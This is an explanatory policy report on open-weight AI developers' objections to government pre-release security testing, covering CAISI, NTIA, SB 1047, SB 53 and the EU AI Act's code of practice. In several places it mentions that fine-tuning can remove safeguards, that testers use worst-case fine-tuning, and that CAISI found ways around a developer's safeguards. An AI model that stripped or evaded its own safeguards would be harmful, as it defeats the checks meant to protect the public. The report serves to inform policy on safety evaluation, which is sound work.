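# Why developers of open-weight AI models object to government security testing before release

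## What government testing before release involves

Governments now test some of the most capable AI models for security risks before their public release. Testers try to find out how much a model could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American program is voluntary. Proposals to make testing compulsory, or to write rules that would lead to compulsory testing, have met opposition from developers who publish their models for anyone to download. They argue that such testing would be unfair to them, expensive, risky for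 their trade secrets or pointless, given how their models reach the public.

### Weights, and control after release

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus fairly ordinary software for doing arithmetic with them. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting the weights until its output is good. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model the company released on October 15 has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time.

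A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs, and users can reach the model only by sending requests to those servers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call such models open source, though strictly that term means releasing more than the weights.

The difference between open and closed models matters most once something goes wrong. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, cut off an account, add a filter, retrain the model or take it offline. It can also choose its users from the start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The restriction worked only because Anthropic held every copy, which is why an unsigned commentary, Live in the Future's *The Government Will Test Every Major AI Model Before Release*,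 bases much of its argument on the case.

An open-weight developer has far fewer ways to fix a problem after release. It can publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, or ask the sites that host the files to take them down. Some people use open-weight models through a cloud company. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies that offer Muse Spark Open, and they could in principle stop offering it. But Meta advertises that the model can also run on a desktop computer, and no one else can patch or recall a copy on someone's own computer, or see what its owner does with it. The owner can also train the copy further, and a modest amount of training can remove many of the safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests.

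The timing of a test matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model a month after launch, the developer can still act on the finding. With an open-weight model, a finding can change what the public receives only if it comes before the weights are uploaded.

### One model's passage through CAISI

CAISI's agreements with AI companies allow it to evaluate models before public release, assess them afterward, and conduct joint research with the companies, according to NIST's May 5, 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

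The company gives CAISI access to the model, often in a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. If the model refuses to answer, testers learn how well its refusals work but very little about what an attacker could do after getting past them. This matters even more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the safeguards. Testers can also train the model on harmful tasks to estimate what a capable attacker could do with it, a method called worst-case fine-tuning. NIST does not say whether CAISI receives the weights themselves or only a private connection to a model on the company's servers. The difference matters to a closed developer worried about theft. A company about to publish its weights has less reason to worry about sharing them, though it may still want to protect its training methods and launch date.

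The tests concentrate on what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center is still better known as CAISI, its name before President Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29, 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The center leads the unclassified evaluations, but its agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Classified testing is probably useful because checking whether a model's advice about a weapon is correct may require comparing it with facts that the government does not publish.

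Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 gives officials up to 30 days to assess a model before the developer releases it to trusted partners (Quartz, 2026). The order also calls for a classified process for measuring advanced capabilities.

CAISI then reports its findings to the company, and few details are public. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes one case in which the center's earlier work with Anthropic found ways around the company's safeguards, which Anthropic then fixed. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements," and the term is accurate. According to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, CAISI has no statutory authority to delay or block a release or to publish its findings. The June order did not change that, because it contains no licensing or clearance requirement.

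After testing, the company decides whether to launch on schedule, strengthen the safeguards first, limit the launch to selected customers, or wait. Live in the Future argues that such a scheme cannot constrain an open-weight developer, who could read an alarming report and publish the weights anyway. That is true, but a closed developer is just as free to ignore the report. Only the closed developer, however, could reverse its decision later if the release proved to be a mistake.

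By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST announced that the total includes work on models that remained unreleased. Live in the Future goes well beyond this by treating all the evaluations as classified tests of unreleased models. NIST gives no breakdown by company, by open or closed weights, or by whether a finding altered a launch, so it is hard to tell from the outside how much effect the program has had.

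CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model before release, but afterward it can download the weights and test them without anyone's agreement. It has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

### Which companies have signed

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to reach testing agreements with the center, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Both agreements continue under updated memorandums of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI joined them on May 5, 2026.

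In May, SecureWorld noted that the center they signed with still lacked permanent legal standing, and one director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that the center's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A company that signs is trusting its unreleased models to the people it negotiated with and to whoever runs the center next year.

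In June 2026 Quartz, citing The New York Times, described Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement, and officials were pressing it to reach one. Meta's spokesman, Francis Brennan, replied that "we hope to sign the agreement soon." Meta's latest model at the time, Muse Spark, was closed, so wanting to publish weights does not by itself explain the delay.

Meta stayed in contact with the government over the summer. Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia attended a White House meeting on August 4, where companies reviewed a draft framework for voluntary testing. The White House finalized the framework that month but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Meta released Muse Spark Open in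 October and said that the model had received extra safety training and had met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework, Chen reports. These were Meta's own checks, and it is unclear from its statement whether CAISI saw the model before release.

No public report found so far shows that Meta has since signed an agreement. The same is true of Nvidia, Amazon and the American start-up Reflection AI, all of which publish open-weight models or have said they will. Any of these companies could have signed one without announcing it.

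Whether a company signed an agreement does not show whether its models are open or closed. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, all signers, have each published the weights of some models and kept others closed, and NIST's announcement does not limit the agreements to closed models.

### What open-weight developers object to

Much of the opposition arises because released weights cannot be recalled. Testing rules tend to be written for developers who can monitor, correct and withdraw a model. Open-weight developers say they cannot promise to do any of this once the weights are public, or take responsibility for what strangers build from them.

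Developers also worry that testing could expose trade secrets. A tester or regulator may ask for unreleased models, training methods or data that would be valuable to competitors, and officials may fail to protect them.

Developers also object that testing slows innovation. It takes money, staff and above all time, and delaying one model holds up everyone who meant to build on it. Developers often link this concern to competition with China. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an August 2026 essay that American open models are critical to challenging Chinese ones and that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

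Some object that the process is unfair because large laboratories can afford it and help to shape it, while small ones have to accept the result. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

Finally, some opponents argue that testing is futile because holding back one American model protects nobody if comparable weights are already online or will soon come from a country that does not test. Live in the Future makes the related argument that thousands of independent researchers can examine published weights more broadly than any government team could.

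The claim about comparable weights rests on the idea of marginal risk, which is the expected harm if a model is released minus the expected harm if it is not, given what existing models and other tools already make possible. Suppose a new open-weight model gives usable answers to 60 of the 100 questions that a would-be weapon maker needs to ask, and a model already free to download manages 57. Testers who examined only the new model would find 60 usable answers, which looks alarming, but if they compared the two models they would find a difference of 3. That difference looks minor, at least if those 3 questions are no harder or more important than the rest.

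The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose the best existing model can answer 75 of the questions, but it is closed, refuses most of them in practice, and has an owner who watches for people asking them. Compared with what an attacker can actually get from that model, the weaker open-weight release may add a lot. Small additions also accumulate over time. Ten releases that each add 3 will together add 30, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small. CAISI is in a position to make such comparisons because its job includes assessing both foreign and American models, but even a thorough evaluation of a single model does not establish its marginal risk.

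### Refusal, opposition and exemption

A developer can raise all of these objections without ever refusing a government body's request to examine a particular model. A company can oppose laws that make testing compulsory and still send each of its models to CAISI voluntarily. A developer that opposes a ban on open weights wants to keep the right to publish them, and may well accept testing in return. When a government leaves open-weight models out of a testing scheme, as the White House did in August 2026, their developers may have neither refused testing nor asked to be exempted.

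Meta's conduct in 2026 does not fit any one of these descriptions. In June it had no agreement with CAISI but said it wanted one, and by August it was campaigning for open weights. On September 29 Zuckerberg signed a White House accord alongside Nvidia's Jensen Huang and leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Meta and Nvidia have thus accepted outside scrutiny in principle, without any commitment that the government will carry it out.

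No public report found so far shows an open-weight developer refusing a particular government test. Some may have refused in private, where talks about access take place. A company can also avoid a test before release without refusing it, by letting the talks run past its launch date.

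## Two American disputes of 2024: the federal inquiry into open weights and California's SB 1047

American open-weight developers made most of their case in two disputes in 2024. A federal agency asked the public whether the government should restrict the release of weights, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have held developers responsible for some of the harm other people did with their models. Neither dispute concerned a government test of any particular model.

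### The comments to NTIA

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, carried out the study. It asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332, according to its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

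Many replies to the federal inquiry relied on marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what people can already do. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) proposed comparing open models with closed models and with older technologies such as search engines. Meta (2024), which had released its Llama 2 model the year before, used both comparisons.

Meta used phishing as its example for older technologies. Criminals sent deceptive emails long before language models existed, and an email does damage only when somebody acts on it. Defenses such as multifactor authentication work no matter how the attacker wrote the message, so withholding a model would achieve little. Meta is probably right about phishing, but this is an easy case for it because writing the message was never the hard part. The argument is much weaker for a weapon that an attacker lacks the knowledge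 to build.

Meta concluded that closed models are not inherently safer, pointing out that thieves can steal their weights, insiders can leak them, and users can get around their safeguards. However, publication guarantees that anyone can get the weights, while a leak is only a possibility. Meta conceded that a developer cannot patch an open model as it would patch ordinary software. It also knew of no way to regain control of released weights that a capable, determined attacker could not defeat.

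Meta treated this as a reason to assess models before release, but it wanted to do the assessing itself. It had already held back the weights of Audiobox, an audio model that could help people impersonate a voice. It also asked the federal government to fund the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and to speed up its work on common tests. Meta opposed "hard law" written before those tests existed, and any rule triggered by the amount of computing used in training. In 2024 it raised the trade-secret objection against foreign governments, asking for protection from demands for access to its models, which it described as forced technology transfer.

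Hugging Face (2024), whose website hosts open-weight models from many developers, was more skeptical of the tests themselves. It said that evaluations were not yet mature or robust enough to govern by, and recommended starting with voluntary reports of which repeatable tests a developer had run. It added that researchers would need open models to practice on to develop better tests. This need not put off pre-release testing until many more models are out, because researchers can develop a test on an old open model and then apply it to a new one before anyone publishes it. Hugging Face had done something similar with its tests for bias in image generators, which it developed on models it could run itself before trying them on commercial systems.

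Hugging Face was also more exact than Meta about when open weights add risk compared with a model behind a company's service. In its account, they do so only when the attacker needs a kind of further training that the service does not offer, the company can recognize malicious output automatically, and its safeguards withstand simple attempts to evade them. If a closed model's filters fail against simple tricks, keeping its weights secret does little to protect anyone. By the same logic, the marginal risk of an open release rises whenever closed developers improve their safeguards, even if the open model has not changed.

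Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, organized a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. In *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), nearly 50 organizations and academics asked for policy based on clear evidence of marginal risk. They accepted that openness may sometimes make risks worse, but they preferred enforcing laws against particular harms, in areas such as civil rights, to restricting general-purpose models. They warned that restrictions might also violate the First Amendment, since some courts have treated published source code as protected speech. In its own announcement, Mozilla more bluntly accused leading AI companies of citing misuse to stifle competition and limit oversight.

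EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes its own models, signed the letter and sent a separate comment. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the group called restrictions on open weights a costly intervention with comparatively little benefit. Databricks, a data company that had just released an open model, wanted regulators to focus on whoever uses a model for a high-risk purpose, which would have left the original developer with few obligations.

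Other commenters thought developers should have to learn more about a model's risks before publishing it. OpenAI (2024) proposed that anyone spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train a model should assess it for catastrophic risks, whether or not they planned to release the weights. For an open model, the assessment should cover changes a malicious user could feasibly make, such as further training. OpenAI argued that small developers should be exempt because the assessment could use up much of their budget, while it would cost at most a small fraction of the budget for a model above the threshold. It also described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware.

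The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) objected that even a careful assessment might miss abilities that nobody predicts and that people find only once many of them experiment with a model. By then the developer cannot withdraw it. Demanding evidence of marginal risk does not answer this objection, because evidence of those abilities would appear only after release.

### Why NTIA advised monitoring

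NTIA adopted marginal risk as its framework but made the test stricter. A risk counted only if it was greater for open weights than for closed ones, and greater for large, potentially dangerous models than for other technology. It could justify restricting a future release only if it also went beyond what already published models made possible. The agency added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another, which some developers' arguments come close to denying.

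In July 2024 NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It reported that no existing model, open or closed, gave would-be makers of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more help than the internet did. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks uncertain. Most of the research covered models already in circulation, so it offered little evidence about future ones.

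NTIA considered whether the government should restrict open weights, monitor them, or leave them alone and perhaps promote them. The restrictive option included a version of what developers most feared, an agency that reviews and approves models before release. *Policy Approaches* listed the possible drawbacks of restrictions: less outside research, investment moving abroad, and little gain in safety if other countries kept publishing comparable models. Leaving open weights alone would have kept the government ignorant of risks as they developed. Monitoring would let it gather evidence and build expertise while developers kept publishing, although NTIA admitted that this too would burden small companies and could expose proprietary information.

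NTIA recommended that, as part of monitoring, the government fund research, set danger thresholds in advance and, "if appropriate," compel audits and disclosures from developers. An appendix showed how a threshold might work for weapons, using a grid of how much expertise a person would need to build a weapon with a model's help and how easily that person could get the materials. If a model enabled someone with a specialized master's degree to make a weapon from materials sold without legal restriction, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If only someone with a doctorate could do it, and the materials were already heavily regulated, officials would do nothing. NTIA also kept licensing before release as a later option, but said that it would burden open-weight developers substantially and should require significant evidence of risk.

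NTIA admitted that the timing of that evidence was a problem. It wanted officials to track what it called the "policymaking runway," the time between a new ability's appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one. During that time, the government can study the ability in the closed model and decide what to do about open ones. But if an open-weight model is the first to have a dangerous ability, there is no runway, and only a test before release would find it in time. Opponents of regulation use the concept of marginal risk, but it also gives the government a reason to ask for early access, since nobody can measure the risk a new model adds without examining it.

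Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, six months after the NTIA report. The testing institute continued under a new name, and its assessments of Chinese open-weight models after their release resemble the monitoring that the report recommended.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. In its final form, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Biden's order had set its reporting threshold at the same number of operations. The cost floor, which Wiener added during the year, kept start-ups and universities outside the bill's scope even if computing became much cheaper.

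The bill would have required a developer to test its own model before release for the ability to cause or materially enable a "critical harm." It defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, or something of similar gravity. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted version and take reasonable care to prevent such harms. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. Every year, a senior officer would have had to send California's attorney general a statement of compliance, and from 2026 an independent auditor would have checked the developer's work.

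Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have demanded a developer's unredacted protocol and taken the company to court, but government employees would not have tested models, and developers would not have needed the state's permission to release them. The bill was therefore much closer to a duty of care with documentation requirements than to a CAISI evaluation, although opponents often spoke of it as though California planned to license AI.

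The bill also required each developer to be able to shut its model down completely. Read literally, this would have made open weights illegal above the thresholds, since developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener amended the text so that the duty covered only training and copies under the developer's own control. In August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued that the requirement would make programmers hesitate to build on open models for fear of losing them, though the final wording gave them no reason to worry about this.

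Liability for modified models was the harder problem. The original developer remained responsible for a copy that someone else had trained further, unless that person had spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a $100 million training run, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, in addition to any damages.

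### The objection from downstream liability

Meta, other technology companies and many academics opposed the bill. One of their objections applied especially to open weights. They argued that the bill would require developers who cannot monitor or block their users to anticipate, before release, everything that people might train the model to do.

The next part of the objection concerned legal liability. "Reasonable care" is an old standard in negligence law, but no court had applied it to the weights of a language model, and Hugging Face had told NTIA that the available tests were not good enough to base rules on. A developer could run every test it knew of and still have a judge decide years later that it should have run another. Cautious lawyers would then advise keeping the best models closed. This would hurt the start-ups and researchers who use open weights because they cannot afford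 to train such models themselves.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, compared SB 1047 to making the manufacturer of an electric motor liable for whatever people built with it. A motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot know which. The comparison is only partly helpful, because liability law usually expects manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, and the bill concerned only catastrophes. The bill also applied a marginal risk test by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

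Wiener and the bill's sponsors, among them the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, replied that developers could already face negligence suits in California if their models helped to cause a disaster. The largest companies had also publicly promised to do much of the testing that the bill required. As for the duty to foresee modifications, developers could rely on worst-case fine-tuning, much as OpenAI had recommended to NTIA in March. (OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August all the same, chiefly because it wanted federal rules instead of state ones.)

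In August Wiener made further concessions. He replaced the original standard, "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, with reasonable care. He also dropped criminal penalties for false statements and a proposed state agency for frontier models. The attorney general could now seek civil penalties only after actual harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

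The amendments resolved the shutdown problem and exempted most people who modify models. They only partly met the main objection, because the original developer was still responsible for cheap modifications. This was deliberate, since attackers are most likely to make these modifications. A law that excused developers from considering them would have ignored the main difference between open and closed weights.

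### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. He expressed general concern about innovation, but his stated reasons did not include liability for open weights, which some developers had raised in campaigning against the bill.

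Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended relying largely on transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
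| Testing | Developer tests for critical harms and takes reasonable care to prevent them | Large developer publishes its method for assessing catastrophic risk and a summary of the results |
| Audits | Independent audit every year | None required; large developer discloses any role played by outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
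| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | No requirement |
| Penalties | Tied to the cost of training | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 makes no exception for open weights, because publishing a model counts as deploying it. But it removes the first step of the innovation objection, since developers have no general duty to prevent harm from other people's modifications. They have to say how they assess risk and then do what they said. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law a positive step. Its opposition in 2024 does not seem to have extended to every state safety rule, though SB 53 required much less of it.

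### Which predictions came true

Meta told NTIA that open models would continue to "match, and exceed" closed ones. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the delay before comparable open models appeared. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months, but not years, behind the best closed ones. Meta was therefore wrong that open models would match the best closed ones, but right that they would keep catching up with earlier ones.

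Meta's criticism of computing thresholds has held up better. NTIA had already found support for it in Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights but beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests. As training methods improve, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will miss a growing number of capable models. But it can still identify the newest and most expensive models, where new dangers may appear first. Mythos, for example, came from Anthropic, one of the richest developers. Newsom had worried more about small, specialized models.

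NTIA's cautious 2024 view of cyberattacks was soon outdated. It suggested that AI might merely continue existing trends in cybersecurity, and that it might help attackers most in the near term with phishing and similar deception. Less than two years later, Anthropic was restricting access to its Mythos model because of its hacking potential. Because the model was closed, this warning came while the government still had some time to act.

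Nobody can check the prediction that SB 1047 would reduce open releases, because the bill never became law. SB 53, a modest disclosure law, provides only weak evidence. It did not stop Meta, a California company, from making a large release, the weights of Muse Spark Open, more than nine months after the law took effect. But this does not show that Meta would have published the same weights if it had been liable for what strangers did with them. On the other hand, Meta had kept the earlier Muse Spark closed even though SB 1047 was not in force, and it had acknowledged in its comments to NTIA that publishing a model might not always make business sense.

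## Meta's refusal to sign the EU code of practice in 2025

The European Union's binding AI law, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began on August 2, 2025. Two weeks earlier, Meta announced that it would not sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which was meant to help developers comply. This is probably the best-known refusal by an open-weight developer, but the commitments Meta turned down concerned its own testing and reporting, and the code did not include a test by the government.

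### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act sets basic duties for every developer of a general-purpose model. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model and show this on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. It must tell companies that build on the model what they need to know. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

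A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source license does not have to prepare the documentation for the AI Office or for other companies. It still has to respect copyright and summarize its training data, which nobody can determine from the weights. Meta's Llama licenses probably did not qualify for this exemption, because they required very large companies to ask Meta for permission.

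The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk." Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities," and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The Commission can also decide that a model trained with fewer operations has systemic risk. By July 2024, Meta had exceeded the EU threshold with its largest Llama 3.1 model, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the exemption would have been little use to it for its strongest models.

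According to the Act's preamble, an open license does not sufficiently justify exempting a model with systemic risk from the rules. The preamble adds that the AI Office especially needs early notice of models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to secure after release. American open-weight developers had cited this difficulty to argue that safety rules did not suit them, but European legislators concluded that the rules should apply earlier.

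Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a model if the developer has not provided enough information to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 92 does not tie these evaluations to a release date, so developers do not have to wait for one before launching a model.

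If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. *Article 93* also allows it to ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives it a more useful power for open-weight models, which is to keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure. To use this power in time, the Commission has to find both preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law and a risk of serious damage before the developer uploads the weights.

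### What the code has developers send, and when

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who chaired the expert groups, published the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on July 10, 2025. This chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

A developer that signs the code must first write a framework explaining how it assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The office may therefore have the document for only about a week before the release.

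The framework describes procedures. Results for a particular model come in a separate model report, which covers:

- the model's design, training method and data, in general terms
- the results of every evaluation relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable
- its safeguards and their limitations, and its protections against theft
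- its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release. The AI Office could therefore receive the full test results for an open-weight model three weeks after the weights have become public and can no longer be withheld.

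CAISI runs its own tests, but under the code the developer tests the model, judges the results and decides whether to release it. The developer normally brings in independent evaluators too, and if it does not, it must explain why in the report. The AI Office reads what the developer sends and can ask for more, but it does not approve the release.

The code makes allowances for open-weight models. A developer's duty to guard a model's weights against theft ends when it publishes them, and does not apply to a model weaker than one already available for download. The code also requires developers to give outside evaluators access after release, and publishing the weights can meet this requirement.

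The code's hardest requirement for an open-weight developer is that safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them, including further training, taking into account how the developer distributes the model. Training a dangerous model to refuse harmful requests would not be enough if anyone who downloads it could train the refusals away. The code suggests alternatives, such as filtering harmful material out of the training data, or withholding the weights at first while a limited group uses the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observed in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, that the code relies on safeguards before release because open-weight models are so difficult to monitor afterward.

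### Why Meta refused and Mistral signed

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on July 18, 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also said it would "throttle" the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

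Kaplan did not name the measures he had in mind, but his complaint about scope has some basis. The Act's preamble allows developers to test models either internally or with outside help, while the code generally calls for outside evaluators. His complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and, under Article 55, show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Signing would have given Meta a much clearer idea of what the Commission would accept.

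Kaplan's statement did not mention open weights, and a closed developer could have made all the same objections. Meta could have argued that open-weight developers cannot meet the code's safeguard requirements, but it did not. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence that the code is incompatible with open weights.

The French company Mistral, which is also known for its open-weight models, signed the code even though it had shared some of Meta's complaints. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* lists Mistral among the European companies that had asked the EU to delay the AI Act for two years, a request the Commission declined. Mistral may have had less choice than Meta, because Europe is its home market, and signing promised fewer inspections.

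Mistral signed the code, but this does not mean that it tested its models more thoroughly than Meta did. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published only a framework for filtering what users type in, with no further testing of its models' abilities. Meta had a fuller safety framework, but had released its latest open-weight models without any public assessment against that framework.

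Companies could also sign part of the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, leaving out transparency and copyright. Since Meta rejected the whole code and gave no details, it is hard to know whether the safety chapter was its main objection.

### Trade secrets

Developers who object on trade-secret grounds worry that officials could be careless, that hackers could steal what a government learns about a model, and that an outside expert might later work for a rival. A promise to punish leaks offers them little comfort, because they cannot make a competitor forget a training method.

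Few open-weight developers have made this objection publicly. Meta had raised it against foreign governments in its comments to NTIA, but Kaplan did not repeat it in his statement on the code. Mistral does not appear to have raised it about the code. Google, whose strongest models are closed, raised it when it signed in July 2025. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage developers from building and releasing models in Europe.

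Publishing a model's weights reveals only part of what the company knows, as the table shows, which is why a company that is about to give its model away might still object.

| Information | After the weights are public | Does a tester looking for dangerous abilities need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Yes, or at least a way to run the model and train it further |
| Architecture | Mostly public, since users need it to run the model | Enough of it to run the model |
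| Training data | Usually secret | Rarely, though it helps to know whether the test questions were in it |
| Training methods | Often secret | Usually not |
| Unreleased versions | Secret | A version without safeguards saves time |
| Developer's own test results | Secret unless the developer publishes them | Useful for finding weak points, but not essential |
| Release date | Public | Yes, in advance, to finish in time |

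Within weeks, the developer will release nearly everything that testers need for worst-case fine-tuning. The exception may be a version without safeguards, which testers can often make themselves. A leak during early access could spoil the launch or let a competitor study the model a little sooner, but the developer would lose only a few weeks' advantage.

The code requires much more sensitive material in the model report. Besides the six-month plans, the report has to include information about new architectures and training techniques that could change the risks from AI more broadly. In the framework, the developer has to estimate when it will have models that reach higher levels of risk, which amounts to a forecast of its own progress. These documents would be valuable to a competitor even if the developer published every set of weights it trained. The trade-secrets objection is therefore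 stronger against these documents than against a test of a model that is about to be public, and a developer that took the objection seriously might prefer the test.

The Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations allows it to ask for more than a model's weights, including source code, access to the servers that run the model, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also have the developer switch off its logs of what the testers do, which keeps the tests confidential but prevents the developer from checking what the testers looked at. Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, however, and testers could rarely justify all of this for a model whose weights they can download.

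The EU protects what it learns from developers in several ways. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish under the code. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must check the expert's information security and consider the expert's business ties to AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It can dismiss an expert who fails to keep secrets, and the developer can object to an expert who lacks independence. The American executive order of June 2026 also has a confidentiality clause.

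The protections have limits. If the Commission takes action against one company, the Commission's file may contain documents from another. The accused company gets redacted versions, while named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the originals if they agree not to share them. The Commission can also disclose information over a company's objection if it finds an overriding reason and gives notice first. Burglars or hackers could also steal the information despite the legal duty of secrecy.

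Some critics think the rules already protect companies too much. A July 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs argued that Article 78 makes it hard for regulators to disclose information, while a company can often obstruct them merely by claiming it is confidential. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this criticism in formal proceedings by letting the Commission require a company to justify its claim for each document, and treat the information as non-confidential if the company fails to do so. How well this works will depend on whether officials have time to challenge the claims.

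### Enforcement since August 2026

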